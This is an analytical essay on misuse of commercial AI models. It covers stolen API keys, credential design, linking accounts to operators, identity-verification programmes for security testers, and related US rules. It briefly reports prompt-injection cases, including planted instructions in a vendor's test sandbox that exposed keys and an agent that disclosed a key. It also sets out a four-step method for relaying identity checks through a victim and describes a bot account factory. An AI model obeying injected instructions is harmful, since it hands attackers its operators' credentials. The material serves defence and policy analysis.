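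Techzine reports that the company Pillar Security used honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) to discover a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Three connected groups of attackers divided the work of finding exposed AI systems, testing them and selling the access. Buyers may not know whose account they are using, and the provider may not know that access has been sold.

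### Models with no provider behind them

Some developers publish their models' files, so an intruder with enough computing power can run a model without a provider account. No provider can then check the principal, compare requests or cut off access. A relying party can refuse a chain whose root it doesn't trust, but much of an intruder's work doesn't involve a relying party. For example, an intruder who runs a port scanner on their own machine doesn't have to show a token to a scanning service.

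Reports from providers reveal little about this kind of access, because each provider mainly sees what happens on its own service. Criminals' advertisements are also unreliable evidence. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes Xantharox, a toolkit that was advertised on the dark web as purpose-built offensive AI but relied on open-source tools and public models such as Gemini. Stolen API keys make this disguise possible, so an attack that seems to come from a private model may have left records with a commercial provider under the key owner's name.

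### Which thefts better credentials would have stopped

Two changes could make stolen credentials less useful. Short-lived credentials expire within minutes or hours, and key-bound credentials require proof of possession of a private key. Neither would hinder an intruder who opened the account, because that intruder would hold the private key and could renew the credential. For the thefts, the likely effects differ:

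| Theft | Short-lived credential | Key-bound credential |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50029: keys in public containers | Would probably have stopped it, if the credential expired before the scanner found it | Would have stopped it, unless the container also held the private key |
| ShinyHunters affiliates: keys taken during break-ins | Would have shortened the three weeks, unless they could obtain new credentials | Would have made a copy useless, but not a machine they still controlled |
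| GTG-50020: keys from a test sandbox | Would have helped only until the next successful injection | Would have made a copy useless, but injected instructions could still have used the sandbox itself |
| METR: key disclosed by an agent | Would have done little while the attacker could return to the server | Would have made a copy useless, but the attacker could have worked from the server |
| GTG-50021: malware on customers' devices | Would have done little while the malware could collect new credentials | Would have helped only if the malware could not copy the private key, and not against use of the device itself |

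GTG-50029 is the strongest case for short credential lifetimes, since a key in a published container can remain there for months. But the program in the container needs a way to get its next credential, and if it uses a permanent password stored in the same container, the scanner can find that instead. A company can avoid this by having its cloud platform verify the running program's identity, as SPIFFE allows, so that a copy of the container elsewhere gets no credential.

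Business Standard (2026) describes an attack from May 2026 that shows the same weakness. According to the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker gained access to a cloud identity with a long-term key. The attacker could not reach the AI models at first, but obtained temporary credentials, gained wider permissions and completed the steps needed for access. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The temporary credentials did not protect the victim because the attacker could obtain them. At nearly 100,000 requests a minute, a credential valid for only ten minutes would allow about a million requests, unless the service set a limit.

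The ShinyHunters affiliates also created new cloud keys in their victims' accounts and forged login sessions to keep their access after a victim changed its passwords and keys. An intruder who can issue credentials can replace each one as it expires. METR's attacker added a login key to the researcher's server for a similar reason. METR has since shortened the life of its credentials and added spending alerts where it can. The alerts may reveal a theft even when the credential looks valid.

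In the GTG-50020 case, keeping the production keys out of the sandbox would have been safer. A gateway outside the sandbox could have added the key to approved requests, so there would have been no key inside for the planted instructions to expose. The attacker could still have sent requests through the gateway, but the vendor could have limited those requests to the models and budget that the evaluation needed.

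Malware on the owner's own machine is the hardest case. Anthropic describes another fake AI service whose malware kept monitoring the victim's device after the victim had reset a stolen account. As soon as the victim logged in again, the malware sent the new session to the attacker. Short session lifetimes don't help much against this, because the malware collects each new session.

Key-bound credentials help if the private key is in a security chip that signs requests but never releases the key, because the malware then can't send the attacker a working copy. If the key is in an ordinary file, the malware can copy it along with the credential. Even with a chip, malware with enough control of the machine can use the chip to sign the attacker's requests and send them from that machine. The attacker loses access when the machine is off, which makes the credential harder to resell. But while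 the machine is on, the provider receives validly signed requests from the owner's usual device and address, so only their content or timing might reveal the attacker.

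## How do investigators trace several accounts to one operator?

Content and timing can also connect accounts that share nothing else. Suppose requests made with ten customers' keys all have the same unusual wording, and each key falls out of use just as the next becomes active. The provider can reasonably suspect that one intruder holds all ten keys, but it still doesn't know who the intruder is or whether somebody hired them.

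People use the word "attribution" for all three findings:

- **Linking accounts:** the same operator controls these ten accounts.
- **Naming the operator:** this person or group gave the instructions.
- **Naming the sponsor:** this government, company or client wanted the work done.

GTG-54002 used its account to write political articles for about 70 fake local news sites. The sites shared hosting behind a single deployment, which let investigators connect them to one operator account. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but could not confirm who had commissioned the articles. The articles took different political sides in different countries, which suggested that customers were paying for them, and some seemed to serve a party with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic found no evidence that a government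 directed the work.

### Levels of evidence and confidence

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides an investigation into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts work out how the intrusion happened, mostly from technical traces. At the operational level, they combine those traces with other information to describe the whole attack and profile the attacker. At the strategic level, they decide who is responsible and why. Linking accounts to one operator is mainly work for the first two levels, while naming a sponsor belongs to the third.

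Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. A log can show which flaw an intruder used, but not the intruder's motive. Rid and Buchanan therefore want investigators to state their conclusions in terms of probability, rather than treat attribution as a problem they either solve or don't.

The range of sources, which intelligence agencies call the aperture, matters most at the higher levels. In 1998, the US government discovered a long series of intrusions into the Department of Defense, NASA and several universities. According to Rid and Buchanan, investigators started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to check for newly installed communications equipment. The investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI provider has no comparable sources,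 and Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

Investigators can connect technical evidence to an organisation by identifying one person. In 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike began with the handle "cpyy", which an intruder had used in several breaches. Registration data linked the handle to a man named Chen Ping. His online photo album had a folder called "office", and the buildings and military hats in its pictures led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several kinds of source support the same conclusion, but they report that other security companies are more sceptical of research into online personas.

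Attribution also takes time and skilled staff. Anthropic needed ten days to map GTG-1002's campaign in 2025, and many victims have no analysts.

### What a provider and a victim can see

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Provider | One card paid for several accounts | The card may be stolen or belong to a reseller |
| Network addresses | Provider | Several accounts used one server | Strangers can share a VPN or proxy |
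| Shared tools and files | Provider | Two accounts worked with the same private program or target list | The tool may be public, or someone may have sold the file |
| Working hours | Provider and victim | The operator's probable time zone | Hours are easy to fake, and agents can run on a schedule |
| Repeated instructions | Provider | Several accounts used the same standing text | People copy each other's templates |
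| Logs | Victim | What the intruder did, and when | The intruder may have deleted entries or used a hijacked machine |
| Malware | Victim | Reused code, language settings, the developer's mistakes | An attacker can plant false clues or rebuild the program |
| Infrastructure | Victim and hosting firms | Servers and domains used in several attacks | The owner may not know that an attacker is using the server |

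Repeated instructions are particularly useful to AI providers for linking accounts. In several influence operations, Anthropic found instruction files that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Operators who change accounts tend to keep such files because they contain accumulated work. Payment details and addresses are easier to replace, and the operators in these cases hid their locations with VPNs, foreign phone numbers, changing accounts and outside services.

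Several matches between accounts count as one clue if they have a single cause. For example, an unauthorised reseller's customers may all share its payment card, address and client program. A private list of stolen passwords that appears in two accounts is better evidence, since few strangers would have the same list.

The provider and the victim also see different parts of an attack. If an intruder asks a model to write a program and then runs it on Ana's web server, the provider has the request and the code but may not learn whether the program worked. Ana's company can see the program and its effects but can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. The company could send the provider a hash of the file, and the provider could search for the account that generated the file. The search would fail if the intruder had changed even one character of the code, or if the provider had not kept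 it.

Outside researchers sometimes help investigators connect accounts to an operator. Anthropic investigated GTG-04001, a Russian operation that produced content for a radio station in the Central African Republic, after a tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. The groups' reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

Operators also make mistakes. The hacker known as Sabu once forgot to turn on the anonymising service Tor before joining a chat that the FBI was watching, and revealed his true network address. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks. Rid and Buchanan note that the most convincing published evidence usually comes from such errors, so careful operators are harder to name.

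### Campaigns that use several providers

A provider sees only its own traffic. An intruder could plan with one company's model, write code with another's and process stolen data with a third's, and no provider would have enough evidence to connect the work. GTG-50020 stole keys for several providers from a single vendor, so splitting work this way does not require much effort.

The main arrangement for sharing such evidence in 2026 is a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. As Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, it initially covered only member firms. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), those members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They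 may share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, including ways to get past their safeguards
- threats, including possible attackers, their methods and technical indicators
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking

Recipients may use the information to profile attackers, but only for safety and security. The agreement could therefore help two providers discover that they have banned the same group, but it defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or manipulate them. Using stolen API keys fits that definition, while opening an account and using a model to attack a hospital fits less clearly, unless the attacker also bypasses the model's safeguards.

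The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, and safety protocols. It gives no example of members matching accounts. The forum planned a trial with AI companies outside its membership, and in May it was still working to include them. The agreement might not cover an intruder who used one member's model and one non-member's.

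A narrower effort deals with distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a Washington think tank brief, reports that in April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced plans to share information through the forum about Chinese copying of their models. Large-scale copying also requires many accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation that used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, which Anthropic attributed to people affiliated with Alibaba. Competing firms have a strong commercial reason to share evidence of distillation, and perhaps a weaker one to share evidence about attacks on other people's networks.

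The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises companies to exchange technical indicators of attacks with each other and with the federal government, and shields specified kinds of sharing from lawsuits. The Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A lapse would not ban sharing, but company lawyers might advise against it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear legal liability.

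### GTG-10007: two students and no named sponsor

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, Hunan. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education technology company, reached a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

The group's members worked in parallel on intrusions, reconnaissance, malware and research into security products, but they shared tools and infrastructure. They also kept target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions from one session to the next. These files are good evidence for linking sessions, even when the tasks look unrelated.

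Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates in computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this, though a person who asked an AI model for help with a job application would reveal this kind of detail.

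It names no sponsor, and the evidence for one is mixed. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule to collect public military and government material, and another program summarised it in the style of intelligence reports, which would suit a state customer. But the operators' hands-on intrusions all targeted victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. The students may have been working for an agency, hoping to sell to one, or gaining experience for their careers.

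Anthropic published no list of technical indicators for this group, so outsiders cannot test whether the workstreams belonged together or whether the two students were involved. CyberScoop's article repeats the findings but adds no separate evidence.

### GTG-20006: a Russian operator and a known group

Anthropic published more about GTG-20006, which attacked government, military and diplomatic targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. One operator is a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz". The group was particularly interested in military drones. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system.

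Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic is claiming only that its evidence fits the earlier reports, not that it established the link independently.

GTG-20006 broke into at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed their DNS records so that guests' devices connected to the attackers' servers, which then offered the guests malware. Microsoft described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's account makes Anthropic's description of the attacks more credible, but use of the same method doesn't prove that the operator is the same, since other groups can copy it.

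| Finding | What Anthropic published in support |
|---|---|
| GTG-20006's tools and attacks belong together | Names of malware and technical indicators, plus the overlap with Microsoft's report |
| One of its operators is a Russian speaker | The handle, but no real name |
| It is linked to Midnight Blizzard | A judgement about methods and targets that agrees with earlier public reports |
| GTG-10007's workstreams belong together | A description of shared tools and files, without indicators |
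| Two of its operators are students | Details of their studies and careers, without names or the underlying records |

Rid and Buchanan observe that publishing indicators lets other defenders search their own logs and may produce new evidence. Publishing them also warns the operator, who may abandon the servers involved. Naming two private individuals would also have risked seriously harming an innocent student if the identification was wrong.

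### What 832 banned accounts show about skill

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, so the accounts are not a random sample of banned users. They counted each account as one "actor", so fewer than 832 people could be behind them.

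Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more users ask for help inside networks that those users had already entered.

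Technical sophistication was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.28, after the researchers removed sophistication from the score to avoid comparing it with itself. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. If these relationships are roughly linear, each factor accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The kind of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used AI to move from one machine to another inside a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

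Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration best distinguishes the most dangerous users. Orchestration is the way a user connects a model to tools so that it can carry out many stages of an attack. Their main example is GTG-1002, which scored 100 with 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its agents chained the stages together and decided for themselves what to do next.

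The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against skill. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across all 832 accounts. The score also includes the model's contribution, so a user who delegates most of an attack to agents will probably score highly for that reason alone.

### Why skill says less about who is responsible

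The study measures danger rather than identity, but the same change affects attribution. Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it. For example, Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, used four or five previously unknown software flaws. Rid and Buchanan considered this strong evidence that few organisations could have built it.

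By 2026, one of GTG-10007's automated workflows had found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. At least two of the group's operators were undergraduates. Anthropic also saw a lone hacktivist, criminals and a state espionage operator run similar campaigns against many victims. Anyone can download PentAGI, a public framework for offensive agents, so two groups that have never met may use much the same tools.

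AI also weakens some other clues. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, which makes it harder to link attacks by matching files. When agents work through the night, the timing of their activity reveals little about their operator's time zone. In an earlier American case against Chinese officers, by contrast, the attackers' software stopped contacting its servers during lunch breaks and at weekends in Shanghai.

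Access to scarce resources is still a clue to who the operator is. Stuxnet's developers needed confidential details of the Iranian plant and probably real centrifuges for testing, neither of which a language model can supply. The intruder's goal is another clue, although criminals can steal secrets to sell to a government.

### What a delegation chain would add

A verified delegation chain could give investigators a direct answer where they now have to combine weak clues, but a false one could send them in the wrong direction:

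| Finding | What a true chain adds | How a false chain misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Linking accounts | The same root appears on requests from several accounts | A stolen key groups the intruder's work with its owner's, and ten stolen keys make one intruder look like ten customers |
| Naming the operator | The login server's record of who started the task | It names Ana, or an employee who doesn't exist |
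| Naming the sponsor | The client or employer, if it is part of the chain | It names a company that the intruder registered to implicate someone else |

Linking accounts would benefit most. Two providers that received requests with the same root could match them without comparing writing styles or code, if they had permission to share the root's identifier and it was the same at both.

A delegation chain identifies the operator only as reliably as the login behind it. If GTG-10007's students had used tokens from their university, the provider could have asked the university who they were, but the students had no reason to use those tokens when they could open other accounts. If an intruder used Ana's credentials, investigators would need to check her devices, her company's logs and the addresses the requests came from.

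A delegation chain rarely includes the sponsor. If an intelligence officer gives a contractor a list of targets by phone, the first digital record names the contractor. GTG-54002's chain would have started with the advertising agency's account, and the agency's customers would have been just as hard to identify.

False evidence about who sponsored an attack is especially dangerous when it matches what investigators already believe. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. A valid signature from an Iranian company would make that assumption look proven, even if the attackers had registered the company themselves.

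## Does checking customers' identity keep intruders out?

An AI provider can make false names harder to use by linking each account to a real person or organisation before it sells access. This is called identity proofing. For a person, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* divide it into three steps: working out which individual the applicant claims to be, checking that the documents are genuine and accurate, and checking that they belong to the applicant. For a company, the provider looks for a matching entry in an official register and checks whether the applicant is allowed to act for the company.

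Suppose Ana shows a provider her passport and takes a live selfie. The provider now has good evidence that the passport is real and that its owner was in front of the camera that day. The check does not show whether she wants to test a server or break into one. It also does not control who uses the account later. Ana could sell access to it, or a thief could steal her login session.

### What providers ask for

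According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, customers who want certain capabilities may have to show a physical government ID and take a selfie. Someone who applies for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic reports that signs of abuse can also trigger a check, as can an account that seems to resell Claude or to operate from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

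When OpenAI announced an ID check for organisations in 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person may now verify only one account or organisation. This limit may do more to keep intruders out than inspecting the ID does. The malware developer who used a new ChatGPT account for each conversation needed only a new email address each time, but would have needed a different person's ID for each account if every account had required one.

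However, OpenAI asks for verification only for some products and models, and customers who fail can keep the access they already have. An intruder can therefore use the other models without showing an identity document.

### Programmes for verified defenders

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse some requests that a professional security tester could legitimately make. When such a request doesn't name a target whose owner could consent, the provider can check the requester instead. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI does it through Daybreak. Daybreak began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

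| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Help with malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Help with authorised break-in tests and with writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Help with authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
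| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, and access to specialised security models |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires more evidence for higher tiers of access. Anthropic asks applicants for Defense Access to prove their identity and describe their work, and aims to decide within two days. An established testing firm applying for Red Team Access must also supply evidence that outsiders can check, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized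 Access.

An in-house team, such as one at Ana's company, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Because this is a general promise about future tests, it is weaker than signed consent from the owner of a particular target. Both programmes also limit how customers share their access. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients, and OpenAI bans resale and use by outside customers.

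An account that gets fewer refusals is worth more to a thief, so the programmes also try to protect accounts after the identity check. OpenAI says individuals in Daybreak must log in with a physical security key whose secret can't be copied off the device. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026. These measures help against an outsider who steals Ana's account, but not against an approved customer who turns to crime.

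A genuine record of security work does not rule out crime either. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate also broke into and extorted. Defense Access is open to bug-bounty hunters, and Anthropic accepts their public profiles as evidence. If the claim was true, the affiliate's profile would have shown payments for real discoveries.

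The published results mostly measure defenders' work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that the company's code-scanning service examined more than 30 million code changes, and that human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. These figures don't show how many intruders applied, passed or gave up. To test the identity checks, a provider could hire testers to apply under false identities, then report how many got through.

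Anthropic's misuse report offers some indirect evidence. All the hackers it describes used the company's more widely available models, and Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. But Mythos also has extra safeguards against misuse and far fewer users, so identity checks may explain little of this. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because of its safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. An intruder who fails one provider's identity check could similarly switch to another model.

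### What US law requires

In January 2021, an executive order told the US Commerce Department to draft rules for checking the identity of cloud customers. The department's January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and collect their names, addresses, payment details and network addresses. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. The proposal dealt mainly with rented computers and might not have covered someone who only sent prompts to a hosted model.

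Later rules address identity through chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), licences to send certain chips to China require the recipient to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorised remote users. KYC is the banking term for checking who a customer is.

The November 2026 rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that cloud computing was not subject to export controls, and repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that no one could have shipped to it without a licence. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way.

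An exporter now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also counts companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

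The rule took effect on 19 November. It could lead data centres to examine their large customers more closely, and Morrison Foerster advises them to review their checks. But the licence depends on where the customer is headquartered and what the exporter knows, and an intruder who sends prompts through an ordinary account uses far fewer than 760 chips. The rule is therefore poorly suited to preventing break-ins. Its purpose is to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get.

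The main provisions of two proposals in Congress from autumn 2026 would not require AI companies to identify their customers. A bipartisan bill would have NIST develop guidance against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). NIST's guidance could still recommend identity checks, and a company might adopt them to show that it had met its duty of care. For now, the checks at Anthropic and OpenAI rest mainly on company policy.

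### Automated accounts and borrowed faces

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who stole API keys from an AI vendor's sandbox, also ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". Bots filled in sign-up forms at exchanges and online marketplaces. They used home internet connections and altered browser profiles to look like separate people, solved CAPTCHAs through a paid service, and read the confirmation emails. The system also completed identity-verification steps, and the criminal saved the verified accounts for later.

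The same criminal had another method that used a real person's identity:

1. The criminal lures a victim to a website that imitates a verification page.
2. The website relays everything between the victim and the real verification service.
3. The victim presents a genuine document and completes the check.
4. The criminal keeps a copy of the document and uses the verified session from another machine.

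A better document scanner would not stop an intruder who relays the identity check to a victim, because the victim's document is real. A live selfie might not help either, because the person on camera is the document's rightful owner. A physical security key stops a fake website from relaying a login, because the key responds only to the real site's address. But if the intruder opened an account with their own key and relayed only the identity check, the key would protect the intruder's account.

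Anthropic describes the account factory as aimed at exchanges and marketplaces, so this case isn't evidence that an AI provider's identity check has failed. But criminals already have tools for getting past identity checks, and a provider that relies on similar checks should expect those tools to be used against it.

Evidence from AI providers mostly concerns weaker sign-up checks. Jayaprakash (2026) reported for Reuters that the distillation campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to make over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic says the operators used two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts, which relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

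At the peak, the 3,500 accounts averaged more than 800 exchanges a day each, which a provider has a fair chance of noticing. Anthropic found that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Those accounts were less conspicuous because they averaged fewer than six requests a day each, and many ordinary customers send more.

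Requiring a passport and selfie for each account would have made both operations much harder to staff. Checks on companies might have helped less. MiniMax, also a Chinese AI company, set up a shell company that had no obvious link to it and resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Such a company can have a genuine registration number and address, and an honest employee who can show a passport.

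### Shell companies, certificates and SIM cards

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easily people can get such companies, and described the experiment in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to form a company discreetly, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies. International standards require these firms to establish who the real owner is. The researchers varied the emails at random. Some senders seemed to come from low-risk countries, others from places associated with corruption or terrorism, and some offered extra money to avoid the paperwork.

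Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made little difference, and offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents.

The experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, but did not test whether a forged one would have passed. AI providers that run a verification programme do ask, and there are far fewer of them, so an intruder cannot write to thousands until one is careless. But a provider that looks up a company in a register depends on how careful whoever formed the company was. Anthropic's minimum age of one year for smaller testing firms would exclude a company formed last week, but not a "shelf company", which an agent registers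 and leaves unused so that a later buyer gets an older registration date.

Code-signing certificates are a closer comparison, because the authority that issues one checks the buyer's identity first. Software makers use these certificates to sign programs so that Windows can show who published them. Malware with a valid signature raises fewer warnings, so criminals want certificates too. In *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák, Kwon and colleagues studied four leading black-market sellers and a collection of recently signed malware. They concluded that by 2017 malware authors more often bought certificates from such sellers than stole them or applied for them directly. By watching one shop's stock, they estimated that it sold roughly $16,000 worth of certificates in about three and a half months.

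The security company Recorded Future reported in 2018 that a basic certificate cost $299 on this market, while one with extended checks and a good reputation cost $1,599. The sellers had obtained the certificates from real authorities using the stolen identities of real companies, whose owners probably did not know. Sellers could still get certificates that required the stricter check, but they charged more than five times as much for them.

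An AI provider is better placed than a certificate authority to stop misuse, because it receives every request from an account and can close the account the same day. A criminal with a certificate can sign malware in private, and the authority may not find out until a victim complains. This makes a verified AI account a riskier purchase for a criminal than a certificate.

SIM-card registration tests the broader policy of identifying everybody. Mexico began requiring phone users to register in 2009 and repealed the law three years later, after officials found that it had not helped to prevent or prosecute crime. Some people had registered phones in the name of the president, Felipe Calderón. Campaigners against registration often cite figures showing that extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8% while the law was in force. Those figures compare one year with the next, and violence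 was already rising, so they can't show that registration increased crime or that it failed to slow its rise.

GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, found no empirical evidence in a 2016 review that mandatory SIM registration directly reduces crime. Its members pay for registration, so they have a reason to be sceptical, but governments that introduced such laws have produced little good evidence that it does. Mexico's experience is a reason not to check every AI user with a weak process. It is less relevant to the defender programmes, where a small group of applicants asks for extra access and the provider can watch how they use it.

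### Who bears the cost

Checks of this kind exclude some lawful users completely. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries and territories it supports, and Daybreak is not available in every region. Neither company accepts digital IDs or photocopies. A researcher who works alone cannot apply for either company's Red tier, even if much of their work is writing code to prove that a flaw is real. The owner of a registered one-person firm may qualify for Anthropic's Red tier if the firm has been publicly credited with a recent discovery. Otherwise, the small-firm route requires a second certified tester.

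Mistakes also shut out honest people. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes completing the ID and selfie steps, seeing a success message, and then being rejected with no way to retry. A reply in another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, confirmed that the system did not support retries at the time. OpenAI now offers another attempt in some cases, but staff still cannot overrule a result. Anthropic allows several attempts and then invites the customer to contact it. The forum complaints show that a mistaken rejection can leave a developer with no other way to get access, but they don't show how often this happens.

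OpenAI has also made the opposite correction by removing access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts that had passed verification. It did this after fixing a fault in its verification process, and it apologised and told those users to apply again.

Identity checks on a national scale can shut out many people. In April 2022, Nigeria barred outgoing calls from more than 70 million phone lines because their owners had not linked them to a national identity number, though most of those owners were presumably not criminals.

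Storing customers' ID documents creates another risk, because stolen ID photos can help a criminal open false accounts, at least where nobody asks for a live selfie. When Anthropic introduced ID checks in April 2026, some users worried about how the company might store and use their data, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification*. Anthropic says that its contractor, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, that Anthropic can view them for purposes such as an appeal, and that neither company may use them for marketing or to train models. These limits reduce misuse by the companies but cannot rule out theft. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers who broke into one of its contractors might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users.

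The gain depends on how many accounts an attacker needs. There is no reliable public price for a verified AI account, but the certificate prices give a rough idea of the scale:

| Operation | Accounts | Cost at $299 each | Cost at $1,599 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intruder with one account | 1 | $299 | $1,599 |
| A group that splits its work over ten accounts | 10 | $2,990 | $15,990 |
| A campaign the size of the one attributed to Alibaba | 3,500 | About $1.05 million | About $5.6 million |

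GTG-2002 demanded more than $500,000 from some victims, so even the higher price for one account would have been a small expense. Ten accounts would still be affordable, although each purchase adds another seller who could cheat the buyer or talk to the police. The cost becomes serious at 3,500 accounts, especially if the provider closes them in batches and the operator has to replace them. A large company could still pay it, but would have a stronger reason to look for another source of training data.

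This favours strict checks for the few customers who want a model to write attack code, and a limit on how many accounts one person can verify. The case for requiring a passport from everyone is much weaker, because a determined intruder can buy access for the price of a laptop, and an honest researcher in Iran cannot get approval even with a real passport.

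## Does being identifiable deter attackers whom courts cannot reach?

An intruder with enough money can get past an identity check, but the check might still deter someone who fears being named. Whether it does depends on what can happen to attackers once investigators identify them. The police can arrest a criminal who lives in the same country as the victim, but not an intelligence officer who attacks from Moscow.

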